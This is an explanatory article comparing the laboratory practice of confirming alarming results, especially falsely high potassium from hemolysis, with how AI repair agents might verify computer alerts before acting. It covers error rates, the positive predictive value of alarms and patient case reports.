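# Confirm-before-treat rules from laboratory medicine, applied to AI agents that repair computer systems

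## From blood sample to treatment, and from alert to repair

Confirm-before-treat rules require hospitals to verify an alarming laboratory result before anyone treats the patient for it. Some alarming results do not reflect the patient's condition, for example because the blood changed after it was drawn or a nurse put the wrong label on the tube. Engineers, and more recently AI agents, face a similar problem when they repair large computer systems in response to automatic alerts, because some of the alerts are false.

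Suppose an emergency doctor receives a potassium result of 6.8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), when the normal range is 3.5 to 5.0. Suppose also that an AI agent in charge of an online shop receives an alert that the shop's database is down. The doctor could begin treatment immediately, and the agent could immediately switch the shop to a standby database. Whether either of them should check first depends partly on what can go wrong between the patient and the result, or between the database and the alert.

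### One blood test

The doctor orders the test, and a nurse draws a blood sample, called the specimen, into a tube and labels it. A porter or a pneumatic tube system carries it to the laboratory, where staff record its arrival and spin it in a centrifuge to separate the blood cells from the fluid. An analyser measures the potassium in the fluid. The laboratory checks and releases the result, and the doctor reads it and decides what to do. Lubin, Astles and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence*, trace the description of this sequence to George Lundberg, who wrote in 1981 of the "life cycle" of a laboratory test. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention named it the total testing process in 1986. It is also called the brain-to-brain loop, a term *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* uses for the whole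 path from choosing a test to acting on the result.

Laboratories divide the process into three phases. The preanalytical phase begins with the doctor's request and ends when the measurement starts, according to the international standard quoted in *Development of a virtual classroom for pre-analytical phase of laboratory medicine*. It includes preparing the patient, drawing the blood and transporting it. The analytical phase consists of the measurement and its technical checks. In the postanalytical phase, the laboratory interprets the result and communicates it. Sources differ on where this last phase ends. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, ends it when the laboratory releases the result and puts the doctor's decision in a separate "post-post-analytical" phase. In practice, a laboratory that doubts a result can warn the doctor but cannot make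 the doctor wait.

US regulations use the same three divisions. They require a laboratory to have written policies for labelling and transporting specimens and for rejecting unacceptable ones (eCFR). By default, the laboratory must also test two control materials of different concentrations on each day that it runs a quantitative test on patients, and the controls must pass before it reports any patient's result. These controls verify the analyser, but they don't show what happened to a patient's blood before it was analysed, because the control material did not go through the same collection and transport. Most laboratory errors arise outside the analytical phase, where, Lubin and colleagues note, laboratories have less control.

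Some results, called critical values, are so abnormal that the laboratory must notify the clinician at once. *Critical insights* traces the concept to a 1972 proposal, also by Lundberg. The US rules require the laboratory to alert whoever requested the test "immediately" when a result indicates an imminently life-threatening condition. This notification does not settle whether the result is true.

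A laboratory that doubts a result can do a rerun, which measures the same specimen again, or request a new sample from the same patient. If blood cells burst in the original tube, a rerun will give 6.8 again, because the fluid in the tube does contain that much potassium. A new sample can expose the error if the second collection goes better than the first. But a different result from a new sample is harder to interpret than one from a rerun, because the patient's potassium may have changed between collections.

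### Why potassium is a good test case

Potassium results account for a large share of hospital alarms. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* (Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues, 2018) counted 5,723 critical values in six months. Potassium made up 17.6% of them, just behind blood oxygen pressure at 17.7%.

Potassium is also unusually easy to measure wrongly. Higgins (2018), in *Pseudohyperkalemia*, explains that blood cells hold potassium at a concentration close to 100 mmol/L, while the fluid around them has about 5 mmol/L. Hemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, releases potassium into that fluid, and rough handling of the blood can cause it. Red cells fill a little under half the volume of blood, so if one cell in fifty bursts, the measured potassium rises by about 1.6 mmol/L, which would turn an ordinary 5.0 into 6.6. A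 high result caused by the specimen, when the patient's blood potassium is not high, is called pseudohyperkalemia.

The size of the error varies too much to subtract it from the reading. *A Fatal Twist in Pseudohyperkalemia* (Devera, Barnes and Lewis, 2024) cites a retrospective study in which potassium readings from hemolyzed samples differed from those of intact ones by 1.9 mmol/L on average, with a range from 0.7 to 4.6. A reading of 6.8 from a hemolyzed sample could therefore mean a true potassium between 6.1, which still needs attention, and 2.2, which is dangerously low. Many analysers report a hemolysis index, an estimate of how much red-cell content has leaked into the fluid, but *Hemolysis Holdup* (Lehman, 2017) warns that the index cannot be used to work out how much of the potassium is spurious.

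If the 6.8 is true, the patient is in danger. The UK guideline *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) classes potassium of 6.5 or above as severe, with a risk of cardiac arrest, and cites reports that more than 30% of hospital patients above that level died. Many of those patients were very ill for other reasons, so potassium did not cause all of these deaths. For severe cases, the guideline recommends insulin with glucose, along with inhaled salbutamol, both of which move potassium from the blood into the cells.

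If the 6.8 is false, the same drugs lower a potassium level that is already normal or low, and a severe shortage of potassium can also stop the heart. Devera and colleagues describe a man whose hemolyzed sample read 5.9. His doctor missed the laboratory's note about the hemolysis and treated him for high potassium, and he died of a cardiac arrest. They judge that severely low potassium probably triggered the arrest, in a patient who was also receiving a heart drug that raises the same risk. In a case Lehman describes, another patient's hemolyzed sample read 7.4, and the doctors waited for a new sample before treating him. The new sample read 8.4, and almost immediately the patient's heart stopped, although he survived. Always confirming before treatment would therefore have been a good rule for the first patient but a bad one for the second.

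### One computer incident

A running computer system produces three kinds of telemetry: metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as how long requests take. Logs record individual events, and traces show the path of one request through the programs that handle it. Monitoring software sends an alert when a telemetry value crosses a preset limit.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated incident response, gives a good example of the later stages. A company releases a new version of its payment service with a fault that makes it keep data in memory and never discard it. As memory fills up, the program pauses more and more often to reclaim space, and payments slow down. The checkout service gets no timely answer and sends its requests again, which adds traffic and slows payments further. Eventually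 response times break the company's service-level objective, its stated target for the service's performance, and an alert goes out. The alert detects a symptom of the faulty release, which may have gone out much earlier.

An engineer or an agent now has to diagnose the problem, which means working out why payments are slow. The next step is mitigation, which is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the cause. Restarting the payment service empties its memory and may bring response times down for a while, but the fault remains and the memory will fill again. A rollback removes the fault by putting the previous version back. Even then, Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when response times are back within the target and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable state. They also point out that actions change the evidence available for later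 decisions. For instance, a restart can erase memory contents that would have identified the fault.

Crume, Cepoi and colleagues' *Incident Management Guide*, which describes practice at Google, advises teams to base alerts on what customers experience and in general to avoid alerts on a system's internal behaviour, because these do not map accurately to harm. An alert that customers cannot pay follows this advice, but an alert that a database is down may not, since a broken monitoring connection could trigger it while the shop is still selling. A potassium result is also an internal reading. It can be alarming when the patient feels well, and that mismatch is one reason to doubt it.

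Computer operators, like laboratories, prefer to notify people quickly. Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of an incident* explains that the first notice to customers often mentions only the affected product, because the company puts speed ahead of detail.

A repair agent is an AI system that investigates faults in a running computer system and can propose or carry out a fix. It can typically read telemetry, configuration, the record of recent releases, and runbooks, which are written instructions for known problems. With the right permissions it can also restart a program, roll back a release, add capacity, redirect traffic, or order a failover, the switch from a main system to its standby. Zhao and colleagues separate an agent's tools into those that read, those that test and those that write, meaning that they change the system. They also distinguish five levels of authority:

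- L0: the software scores or ranks data that people supply.
- L1: it retrieves information and recommends, and a person carries out every step.
- L2: it chooses its own queries, but a person approves its conclusions and every change.
- L3: it carries out a specific, limited change once a person has approved it.
- L4: it investigates and then carries out reversible changes of kinds that people approved in advance.

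Few published systems have gone beyond L2, and only two of the 22 in the survey used write access. A false alert matters most at L4, where no person checks the reading before the repair. It can still do harm at lower levels if a hurried engineer approves whatever the agent recommends.

Zhao and colleagues also describe the agent's choice formally. At each moment *t*, the agent picks a query, a test, an action, an escalation to a person, or a stop. Any action *a* it picks must belong to a set *A*(*t*) of actions that it may take without a new human decision. More telemetry can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but that does not give it more permission. A confirmation rule would fit here as a precondition in the policy that defines the set. For example, failover would belong to *A*(*t*) only after a suitable second reading had agreed with the first. Most of the difficulty is in deciding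 what counts as a suitable second reading.

### How the stages match

| Stage | Blood test | Computer incident |
|---|---|---|
| Preanalytical: request | Doctor orders a potassium test | Engineers choose what to record and where to set the alert limit |
| Preanalytical: collection | Nurse draws the blood and labels the tube | Service produces telemetry tagged with its name and machine |
| Preanalytical: transport and preparation | Tube travels to the laboratory; staff separate fluid from cells | Monitoring software samples, averages and forwards the telemetry |
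| Analytical | Analyser measures potassium | Monitoring software calculates a value and compares it with the limit |
| Postanalytical | Laboratory checks the result and phones the clinician if it is critical | Alert reaches an engineer or a repair agent |
| Decision | Doctor weighs the result against the heart tracing and the patient's history | Diagnosis |
| Action | Treatment | Mitigation |
| Follow-up | Repeat potassium tests over the next 24 hours | Check that response times and queues have recovered |

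This analogy is a proposal to be tested against records of real outages and the behaviour of real agents. It is already inexact because "the same specimen" has no exact counterpart in computing. Blood travels to the analyser before it is measured, whereas a computer usually takes its measurements on the spot and sends the numbers. The closest equivalent to a rerun is reading the stored metric again, and the closest to a new sample is sending a new request to the database, preferably over a different network path.

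Repeating a measurement also takes more effort in medicine than in computing. A new blood sample requires a needle, a nurse and another trip to the laboratory. *New insights in preanalytical quality*, by Plebani, Scott and colleagues, identifies transport as the largest contributor to the wait for results and reports an estimate that every 50 mL of blood drawn raises a patient's risk of hospital-acquired anemia by 18%. Reading a metric again takes seconds at most and almost no resources, so a repair agent has less excuse than a doctor for skipping the check. But an agent can query the same stored metric fifty times, get the same wrong number each time, and learn nothing after the first query.

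The other difference is how quickly a problem can spread. One patient's high potassium does not spread to other patients, but a software fault can reach every region of a worldwide service almost at once. On 12 June 2025 Google added a policy with blank fields to the system that checks customers' usage quotas. According to Google's account, quoted in *14th June 2025* (Willison, 2025), the policy data was "replicated globally within seconds". The quota-checking programs began to crash in region after region. According to btw.media's *One policy every region*, engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. ilert's *Postmortem Library* puts the switch that restored most services at 11:30, about forty minutes after the crashes began, and reports that most regions were stable within two hours.

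A repair agent would have had time to take a second reading in this outage. The fault had spread before anyone could have responded, and a few more seconds would hardly have lengthened a two-hour recovery. Delay does more harm when a fault is still spreading and quick action could contain it. But a mistaken repair can spread through the same channels as the fault, and an agent that sends a wrong configuration change to every region may break all of them before it reads the next metric.

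## How often laboratory results mislead, and in what ways

One large American laboratory recorded about one error per 430 results. In a Swiss emergency department, about a third of the high potassium results that doctors repeated were normal the second time. These figures are compatible because the American one covers all results and the Swiss one covers only alarming results. A confirmation rule applies to alarming results, so whoever writes one needs a figure like the Swiss one, which is harder to find.

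The American figure comes from *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (Lin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied a core laboratory, the central laboratory that handles most routine tests, from January 2022 to May 2023. They combined records of interventions by laboratory technologists, incident reports from doctors and other hospital staff, and automated searches of the laboratory's information system. The laboratory reported 37,680,242 billable results from about 11 million specimens, and the researchers found 87,317 errors, equal to 0.23% of results or 0.79% of specimens.

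Of these errors, 85,894 (98.4%) were preanalytical, 451 (0.5%) analytical and 972 (1.1%) postanalytical. Hemolysis accounted for 60,748 errors, or 69.6% of the total. Without hemolysis, 26,569 errors remain, about seven per 10,000 results, and 94.6% of them are still preanalytical.

The 0.23% includes errors that technologists caught before a doctor could act on them and omits errors that nobody noticed, so it is not the chance that a doctor is looking at a false result. The researchers also used the same error count to calculate the rate per result and the rate per specimen. One hemolyzed tube can spoil several results, so if the laboratory counted each tube once, the share of results affected was higher than 0.23%.

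Older studies found errors spread more evenly across the phases. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* gives their ranges as 61.9–68.2% preanalytical, 13.3–15% analytical and 18.5–23.1% postanalytical. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors* (van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) found that 77.1% of 327 errors in voluntary incident reports were preanalytical. Differences in how the studies searched for errors probably explain much of the gap. Software can find every tube with a high hemolysis index, but a misread result is counted only if somebody notices and reports it.

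### Why published error rates differ

*From errors to excellence* (John, Favaloro and colleagues, 2025), a review of 83 publications, cites preanalytical error rates from 0.1% to 9.3%, and a rate of almost 25% at one Australian hospital. It also notes that the field has no universal definition of a laboratory error. *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections* (Arain, Alhawil and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled worldwide average of 1.99% for rejected samples. It reports that published rates within Saudi Arabia alone range from 0.065% to 12.1%, a nearly two-hundredfold difference.

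The rates vary partly because laboratories count different things. The Saudi hospital laboratory that Arain and colleagues audited received 905,018 test orders in 25 months and rejected 35,476 of them, or 3.92%. Based on the recorded reasons, the researchers judged that 15,495 of these rejections would have happened even with a perfectly collected specimen, for example because the test was unavailable or the reagents had run out. Without these, the rate falls to 2.21%. The Saudi laboratory with the 12.1% rate also counted samples that never arrived, which were its most common error. A missing sample delays care but cannot mislead a doctor, because it produces no result.

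Laboratories also differ in what they do with a faulty sample. Dündar, Özbek and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Time Determine Preanalytical Quality?* that a university hospital in Istanbul rejected 4,365 of 552,450 specimens, or 0.79%. Technicians rejected any sample that looked hemolyzed on arrival. If only the analyser detected the hemolysis, the laboratory released the result with a comment, sometimes advising a new sample, and did not count the specimen as rejected. The rejection rate therefore leaves out the hemolyzed samples most likely to mislead, since their results were sent to doctors.

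Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing denominator-consistent Six Sigma benchmarks for venous blood specimen rejection*, found a still lower rate, with ten hospitals in western China rejecting 42,060 of 21,319,200 blood specimens (0.197%). Only 2,208 of the rejections were for hemolysis, about one specimen in 9,700, whereas Lin and colleagues recorded hemolysis in about one specimen in 180. Nurses' technique is unlikely to differ enough between western China and St. Louis to explain this roughly fifty-fold gap. The hospitals probably released many hemolyzed samples instead of rejecting them, and some specimens in the total were for tests that do not require a hemolysis check. Counting mild cases raises the rate. At a public hospital in San Francisco, where an analyser graded the hemolysis in potassium samples, 3.1% of all samples and 7.5% of those from the emergency department showed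 at least slight hemolysis.

| Source | What counted as an error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Rejected blood specimens | Blood specimens | 0.197% |
| Lin and colleagues | Errors found in three kinds of record | Results | 0.23% |
| Lin and colleagues | The same errors | Specimens | 0.79% |
| Dündar and colleagues | Rejected specimens, without hemolysis that only the analyser detected | Specimens | 0.79% |
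| Arain and colleagues | Rejections for a fault in the specimen | Test orders | 2.21% |
| Arain and colleagues | All rejections | Test orders | 3.92% |

Rates also vary within one hospital. In Istanbul, the emergency department had 1.92% of its specimens rejected and the outpatient clinics 0.34%. Across the hospital, the rate was 1.98% between four and eight in the morning and 0.45% between eight and noon. Early-morning specimens from intensive care had the highest rate, 5.13%. At Arain and colleagues' hospital, by contrast, urgent orders failed half as often as routine ones (1.25% against 2.51%). They suggest faster transport and more experienced staff as possible reasons, but had no data to test either. To know how far to trust its results, a hospital has to measure its own error rate, preferably by department.

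### The main causes of false results

A spurious result is a reported value that does not reflect the patient's true state, whatever the cause. The table lists the main causes. *A case of severe pseudohyperkalaemia due to muscle contraction* (Van Elslande, Dominicus and colleagues, 2020) gives the cell-count limits and cites the figures for hemolysis and EDTA. The figure for drips comes from *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, and the figure for mislabelling comes from Plebani and colleagues.

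| Cause | Typical false reading | How common, or in whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hemolysis | High potassium | Up to 3.3% of routine samples |
| EDTA, an additive in some tubes | High potassium, low calcium | 0.5% of routine samples |
| Fluid from a drip | Depends on the fluid | 1.9% of errors in a 2006 study |
| Fist clenching or struggling | High potassium | Patients who tense their muscles during collection |
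| Fragile white cells | High potassium | Patients with over 50 billion white cells per litre, mostly in leukemia |
| Potassium from platelets | High potassium | Patients with over 500 billion platelets per litre |
| Platelet clumping | Low platelet count | Patients whose platelets stick together in EDTA |
| Interfering antibodies | High or low hormone and heart-damage tests | Patients who carry such antibodies |
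| Biotin | High or low hormone and heart-damage tests | Patients who take high-dose supplements |
| Excess fat or protein (pseudohyponatremia) | Low sodium | Patients with very high levels of either |
| Mislabelling | Any | At most 0.1% of samples |

**Hemolysis.** Red cells can burst while blood is being drawn, if the needle is narrow or the suction is strong, or later, for example in a pneumatic tube system. Burst cells release potassium, magnesium and several enzymes that laboratories measure. They also release hemoglobin, a red protein whose colour interferes with tests that measure how much light a sample absorbs.

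Red cells can also leak potassium without bursting. Refrigeration causes this in ordinary blood. In familial pseudohyperkalemia, an inherited condition, the leak occurs even at room temperature, and Van Elslande and colleagues cite three patients whose potassium readings rose by 1 mmol/L within two hours. Because the cells remain whole, hemoglobin does not escape and the hemolysis index stays normal.

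Some blood collection tubes contain a potassium salt of EDTA, a chemical that prevents clotting by binding calcium. A potassium test needs a tube without it, but EDTA can contaminate the sample if a nurse fills the tubes in the wrong order or pours blood from one tube into another. Each EDTA molecule brings two or three potassium ions with it, depending on the salt. Van Elslande and colleagues calculated that if 10% of the fluid in a sample came from a tube with the three-potassium salt, the potassium result would be 3 mmol/L too high.

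Smaller amounts of EDTA may be more typical. The survey behind the 0.5% figure found 22 contaminated samples among 4,789, but it counted any sample with more than 0.1 mmol/L of EDTA, which is enough to add only 0.2 or 0.3 mmol/L of potassium. EDTA also makes the measured calcium too low. High potassium with low calcium is common in kidney failure, so a contaminated tube can produce two false results that appear to confirm each other.

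If a nurse draws blood from an arm that is receiving a drip, the sample may be partly infusion fluid. A glucose drip then gives a very high glucose result, and a potassium drip gives a high potassium result, while the extra fluid dilutes most other substances. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* reports that this kind of contamination fell from 20.6% of errors in a 1996 study to 1.9% when the same researchers repeated it in 2006, a drop the researchers attributed to corrective measures.

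Working muscles release potassium, and a tourniquet keeps it in the arm. Van Elslande and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers contracted their forearm 10 to 15 times under a pressure cuff. Potassium in blood from that arm rose by as much as 1.7 mmol/L, but it was not high in blood from the other arm. The analyser therefore measures the sample correctly, but the sample does not represent the blood in the rest of the body.

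Van Elslande and colleagues' own patient was a ten-month-old boy with a fever and a cough, whose potassium was 6.9 mmol/L. He had struggled so hard during the collection that two nurses had to hold him. The sample showed no hemolysis, and a rerun gave 7.1. The staff drew a new sample from his other forearm, quickly and without difficulty, 67 minutes after the first. Its potassium was 3.7, and his heart tracing was normal.

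The researchers attribute the error to his muscles because they had excluded the other causes, but they call this evidence circumstantial. They did not measure EDTA directly. They describe the calcium and magnesium in the original sample as normal, but their table lists both slightly below the reference range, so some EDTA from a tube may have contaminated the sample.

**White cells and platelets.** In some leukemias the blood contains ten or more times the usual number of white cells, and many of them are fragile. They can break in the tube and release potassium just as red cells do, but without the hemoglobin that would reveal it. Platelets, the small cell fragments that help blood clot, release potassium during clotting. This raises potassium much more in serum, the fluid left after a sample clots, than in plasma, the fluid from a sample kept from clotting by an additive. The difference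 is small when the platelet count is normal.

Platelets can also make their own count falsely low. In some people's blood, EDTA makes them stick together, and the counting machine counts each clump as one larger cell. The patient then appears to have too few platelets and a high risk of bleeding.

Many hormone tests, and the troponin test for heart damage, use manufactured antibodies to find their target. In a common design, two antibodies both attach to the target. One captures it and the other carries a signal, so more target produces more signal. Some patients have antibodies of their own that link the two manufactured ones when no target is present, which makes the result falsely high.

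Biotin, a vitamin that people take as a supplement, interferes with a different part of the test. Some manufacturers use it to fix the antibodies to a surface. Large amounts of biotin in the blood occupy the places where the antibodies should attach, which weakens the signal. If a stronger signal means more of the substance being measured, the reading is then falsely low, so a troponin test can miss a heart attack. In other tests, a weaker signal means more of the hormone being measured, so biotin makes the reading falsely high.

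**Pseudohyponatremia** is a low sodium result in a patient whose sodium is normal. Sodium dissolves in the watery part of plasma, which normally makes up about 93% of its volume. Many large analysers dilute a fixed volume of plasma before measuring it, so their results are reliable only if the plasma contains the usual share of water. Suppose the water contains 150 mmol/L of sodium. The result for normal plasma is then 150 × 0.93, or about 140 mmol/L. If extra fat or protein lowers the water share to 84%, the same concentration in the water gives a result of 150 × 0.84, or 126 mmol/L, which looks like a serious shortage.

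Antibodies, biotin or blood fats in a patient's sample can distort a result even when no one makes a mistake. The analyser still passes its daily controls, because the control material contains none of these substances. Laboratories therefore probably miss many of these cases, and the 451 analytical errors that Lin and colleagues recorded may be a considerable undercount.

A nurse may mislabel a tube with another patient's name, or draw blood from the wrong person. The laboratory then measures the blood correctly but reports the result for the wrong patient. A swap between two patients can give one doctor a false alarm and the other a reassuring result for a patient who is ill.

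Laboratories record few labelling or identification errors. Arain and colleagues' laboratory rejected 0.015% of test orders for such errors, and the hospitals in Xie and colleagues' study rejected about 0.011% of specimens for them. But laboratories reject a tube when its label is missing or does not match the order, so a tube with a valid label and the wrong patient's blood passes the check.

### Falsely normal results

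An error that raises a normal potassium reading to 6.8 mmol/L can also make a low potassium level look normal. The San Francisco hospital looked for such cases among 94,783 potassium orders over six months. It found 57 hemolyzed samples with readings from 3.5 to 3.8 mmol/L, the bottom of the normal range, where even slight hemolysis could hide a low level. Another 22 hemolyzed samples read below 3.5, so the true values were probably even lower.

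In one of these patients, potassium was 3.5 in the hemolyzed sample and 2.8 in a new sample 24 minutes later. Another patient's hemolyzed sample showed 3.3. The laboratory phones the doctor when potassium falls below 3.0, so it did not call. Fifty minutes later, a new sample showed 2.4, a dangerously low level. The hospital's researchers chose which cases to describe in detail because later samples had confirmed the problem, so the cases show that hemolysis can hide a potassium shortage, but not how often it does.

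A rule that requires alarming results to be confirmed would not have helped either patient, because neither reading was alarming enough to trigger it. To catch such errors, a hospital also has to check the quality of samples whose results look normal. The same problem can affect the confirming test. If the first result was correctly low but the second sample is hemolyzed, the repeat test may come back normal and lead the doctor to dismiss the first result.

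### Repeated potassium tests in Basel

*Hyperkalemia or Not?* (Stephan, Riede and colleagues, 2025) examined how often a high potassium result is followed by a normal one on a repeat test. Three years of emergency department records from University Hospital Basel included 2,440 patients with an initial potassium of 5.0 mmol/L or more and a repeat test on the same day. The repeat was high again in 1,576 patients (65%) and normal in 864 (35%). The initial sample was hemolyzed in 597 of those 864 (69%). The cause in the other 267 is unknown. Some of these samples may also have been hemolyzed, since the hospital tested some samples as whole blood, in which hemolysis is hard to see.

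The size of the initial reading was a poor guide to whether it was true. The median was 5.4 mmol/L both for readings that a repeat supported and for those it contradicted. The highest supported reading was 10.3, and the highest contradicted one was 29.9, far beyond what a living patient could have. An absurd value is therefore good evidence of an error, but most of the false results in Basel were only mildly high and could not be told apart from the true ones by size.

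Stephan and colleagues counted only patients whose doctors ordered a repeat test, so their data do not support their conclusion that a third of all high potassium results in the emergency department were false. Doctors may repeat a test because they doubt the result, which would make false results more common in this group than among all patients with high potassium. They may also repeat it because the patient is very ill, which could make false results less common.

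A normal repeat doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, either. The researchers acknowledge that a patient's potassium may have been high only briefly, for example during a temporary excess of acid in the blood, and that some of the repeats may have been falsely low. Their definition would also count a truly high result as false if treatment had lowered the potassium before the repeat. Because the limit was 5.0, a patient who went from 5.0 to 4.9 would have counted as a false alarm, although a difference that small can arise between any two blood samples. These explanations are most plausible for the 267 cases without detected hemolysis.

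The 35% is therefore best read as a rough estimate for mildly high results that a doctor chose to repeat. It should not be applied to results of 6.5 and above, where doctors have to decide whether to give emergency treatment. The study does not give a separate rate for that range.

### How a small error rate produces many false alarms

The positive predictive value is the share of alarming results that are true. It depends on how often the test gives a false alarm and on how many of the tested patients have the problem. In Basel it was 65%, if every alarming result with a normal repeat is counted as false.

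In an invented set of 10,000 potassium samples, 300 come from patients whose potassium is truly high. The laboratory detects all 300, but it also wrongly reports high potassium in 1.6% of the other 9,700 samples, or about 155. Doctors therefore receive about 455 high results, of which 66% are true (the positive predictive value) and 34% are false. A 1.6% error rate produces this large a share of false alarms because patients without high potassium outnumber those with it by about 32 to one.

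In general, let *p* be the share of patients who have the problem, *s* the share of those whose result is high, and *f* the share of everyone else whose result is high by mistake. Then

positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At the same 1.6% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true varies greatly between groups of patients. In a kidney ward where 2,000 of 10,000 samples are truly high, there would be 128 false alarms, and 94% of all alarms would be true. Among healthy people at a routine check-up, with perhaps 30 truly high samples in 10,000, there would be about 160 false alarms, and only 16% of all alarms would be true. If better sample collection halved the false-alarm rate in the original example to 0.8%, the share of true alarms would rise from 66% to 79%.

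The same formula applies to computer alerts. Suppose monitoring software checks each of 1,000 servers once a minute, and one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a failure. The software makes 1.44 million checks a day, so it sends about 144 false alerts. If five servers fail that day and the software detects all five, about 3% of its alerts are true, even though 99.99% of its checks on healthy servers are correct.

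A laboratory can use information about the sample to tell doubtful results from reliable ones. Suppose that in the potassium example, hemolyzed samples produced 69% of the 155 false results, as in Basel, and 5% of the 300 true ones. Of the 122 high results from hemolyzed samples, 107, or 88%, would then be false. Of the other 333 high results, only 48, or 14%, would be false. The 5% is a guess, because the Basel figures cover only false results.

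Even if 88% of high potassium readings from hemolyzed samples were false, a doctor could not safely ignore one, because 15 of those 122 patients really would have high potassium, as the patient in Lehman's report did.

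## What has happened to patients treated on false results

Doctors acting on false laboratory results have given potassium-lowering drugs to patients who did not need them, removed organs from women who did not have cancer, and transfused blood of the wrong group. Most of the evidence comes from reports of single patients, which show that such harm can happen but not how often. In the few studies that have followed larger groups of errors, most errors did not change the patient's treatment.

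### A death after treatment for high potassium

The patient in Devera and colleagues' report, whose hemolyzed sample read 5.9 mmol/L, was a 54-year-old man who came to an emergency department after two or three weeks of chest pain. He blamed his diet and had started a juice cleanse a week earlier. His swollen legs and congested lungs suggested heart failure.

His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, suggested low potassium. High potassium typically makes the T wave, a bump that follows each heartbeat, tall and pointed, but his T waves were flat and followed by small extra waves called U waves. His QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset, was too long. The ECG machine did not flag these signs, and the doctor missed them.

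Along with the high potassium, the blood test showed low sodium and raised creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. Devera and colleagues suggest the doctor may have missed the laboratory's note about hemolysis because the electronic record did not display it clearly. They also think the juice and weak kidneys may have made the high potassium seem plausible.

The man's heart then developed a fast, irregular rhythm. On the advice of cardiologists, he received three drugs, including amiodarone, which controls the rhythm but lengthens the QT interval. He also received five treatments for high potassium. Four lower the potassium level: albuterol (salbutamol), insulin with glucose, bicarbonate, and furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete potassium. The fifth, calcium, protects the heart without lowering potassium.

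Soon afterwards he became unresponsive and had no pulse. The monitor showed torsades de pointes, a dangerous rhythm that both low potassium and a long QT interval make more likely. The team mistook it for another lethal rhythm, ventricular fibrillation, and gave him more amiodarone and more bicarbonate. The treatment for torsades is to give magnesium and stop any drug that lengthens the QT interval. The man died, and the autopsy found no heart attack.

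Devera and colleagues identify several checks that could have stopped the treatment or limited it:

| Available check | What it could have told the doctor |
|---|---|
| Laboratory's hemolysis report | The potassium reading was unreliable |
| First ECG | The heart showed signs of low potassium |
| Earlier ECGs, or a second one | Whether the abnormalities were new or changing |
| Medical record | The patient's usual kidney function and any earlier high potassium |
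| Sodium result | Few conditions cause low sodium together with high potassium, so both needed a repeat test |
| Size of the reading | 5.9 does not usually call for aggressive treatment in a patient without symptoms or ECG changes |
| New sample before treatment | Whether the potassium was really high |
| Repeat test within an hour or two of treatment | Whether the potassium had fallen too far |

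The size of the reading was a weaker safeguard than the others. Devera and colleagues note that doctors also treat milder cases if the patient has heart disease or poor kidney function, and this man appeared to have both.

The published account gives no potassium result after the 5.9, so the low potassium is an inference. Hemolysis alone does not establish it, because subtracting the average error for hemolyzed samples gives a true potassium of 4.0 on arrival, which is normal, while subtracting the largest error gives 1.3. The argument for low potassium therefore depends on the ECG and on the four drugs that lowered whatever level he had. The ECG is open to some doubt, because the man had a conduction fault that can make the QT interval look longer than it is. Amiodarone and heart failure also raised his risk of torsades. The treatment for high potassium probably contributed to his death,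 but nobody can tell whether he would have survived without it.

### False high potassium in blood cancers

In another case, doctors did measure the low potassium. *Pseudohyperkalemia Due to Leukemia* (Golzy and El-Okdi, 2023) describes a 66-year-old man with lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. His potassium was normal when he entered hospital but later read 6.3 mmol/L. His doctors suspected that dying cancer cells were releasing potassium into his blood and began treatment.

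Over the next several days his white cell count rose from 34 billion to 146 billion per litre, and his potassium readings stayed high despite the drugs. When the readings peaked at 7.2, the doctors gave him two rounds each of three potassium-lowering treatments. His heart then began to race, and they needed another drug to stop the racing. By then his ECG had begun to show signs of low potassium. The laboratory then let a sample clot before spinning it, which protects fragile white cells, and measured his potassium at 2.4. The doctors gave him potassium and he stabilised.

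*Pseudohyperkalemia in chronic lymphocytic leukemia*, a one-page guide for doctors by Gudgeon and Pereira (2023), states that 35% of patients treated unnecessarily for high potassium developed severe hypokalemia, or low potassium, with levels between 2.2 and 2.8.

The 35% figure comes from a 2021 study of patients with this slow-growing leukemia at one hospital. The researchers found 119 episodes of high potassium between 2008 and 2018 and judged 49 of them to be false. Doctors treated 17 of the 49, and the treatment caused low potassium in six of those 17, or 35%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 62%. (Doctors also treated 35% of the false episodes, 17 of 49, so the two percentages are easy to confuse.) Of all 49 false episodes, 12% ended in low potassium.

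Some of the 49 may not have been false. The researchers counted an episode as false if a repeat test was normal, or if the patient had neither the usual risk factors nor the ECG changes of high potassium. But a normal ECG is weak evidence against high potassium. *Differentiating Pseudohyperkalemia From True Hyperkalemia* (Dewey, Mastenbrook and Bauler, 2020) cites a finding that up to 60% of patients with potassium above 6 have no ECG abnormalities.

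The false readings in the leukemia study were higher than the true ones, so Gudgeon and Pereira list a potassium of 6.5 or more as a clue that the result is false in a patient with this leukemia and a very high white cell count. The UK guideline classes the same level as severe. A hospital that waived confirmation for the most extreme readings because they seemed the most urgent would therefore waive it for many of the false readings in these patients.

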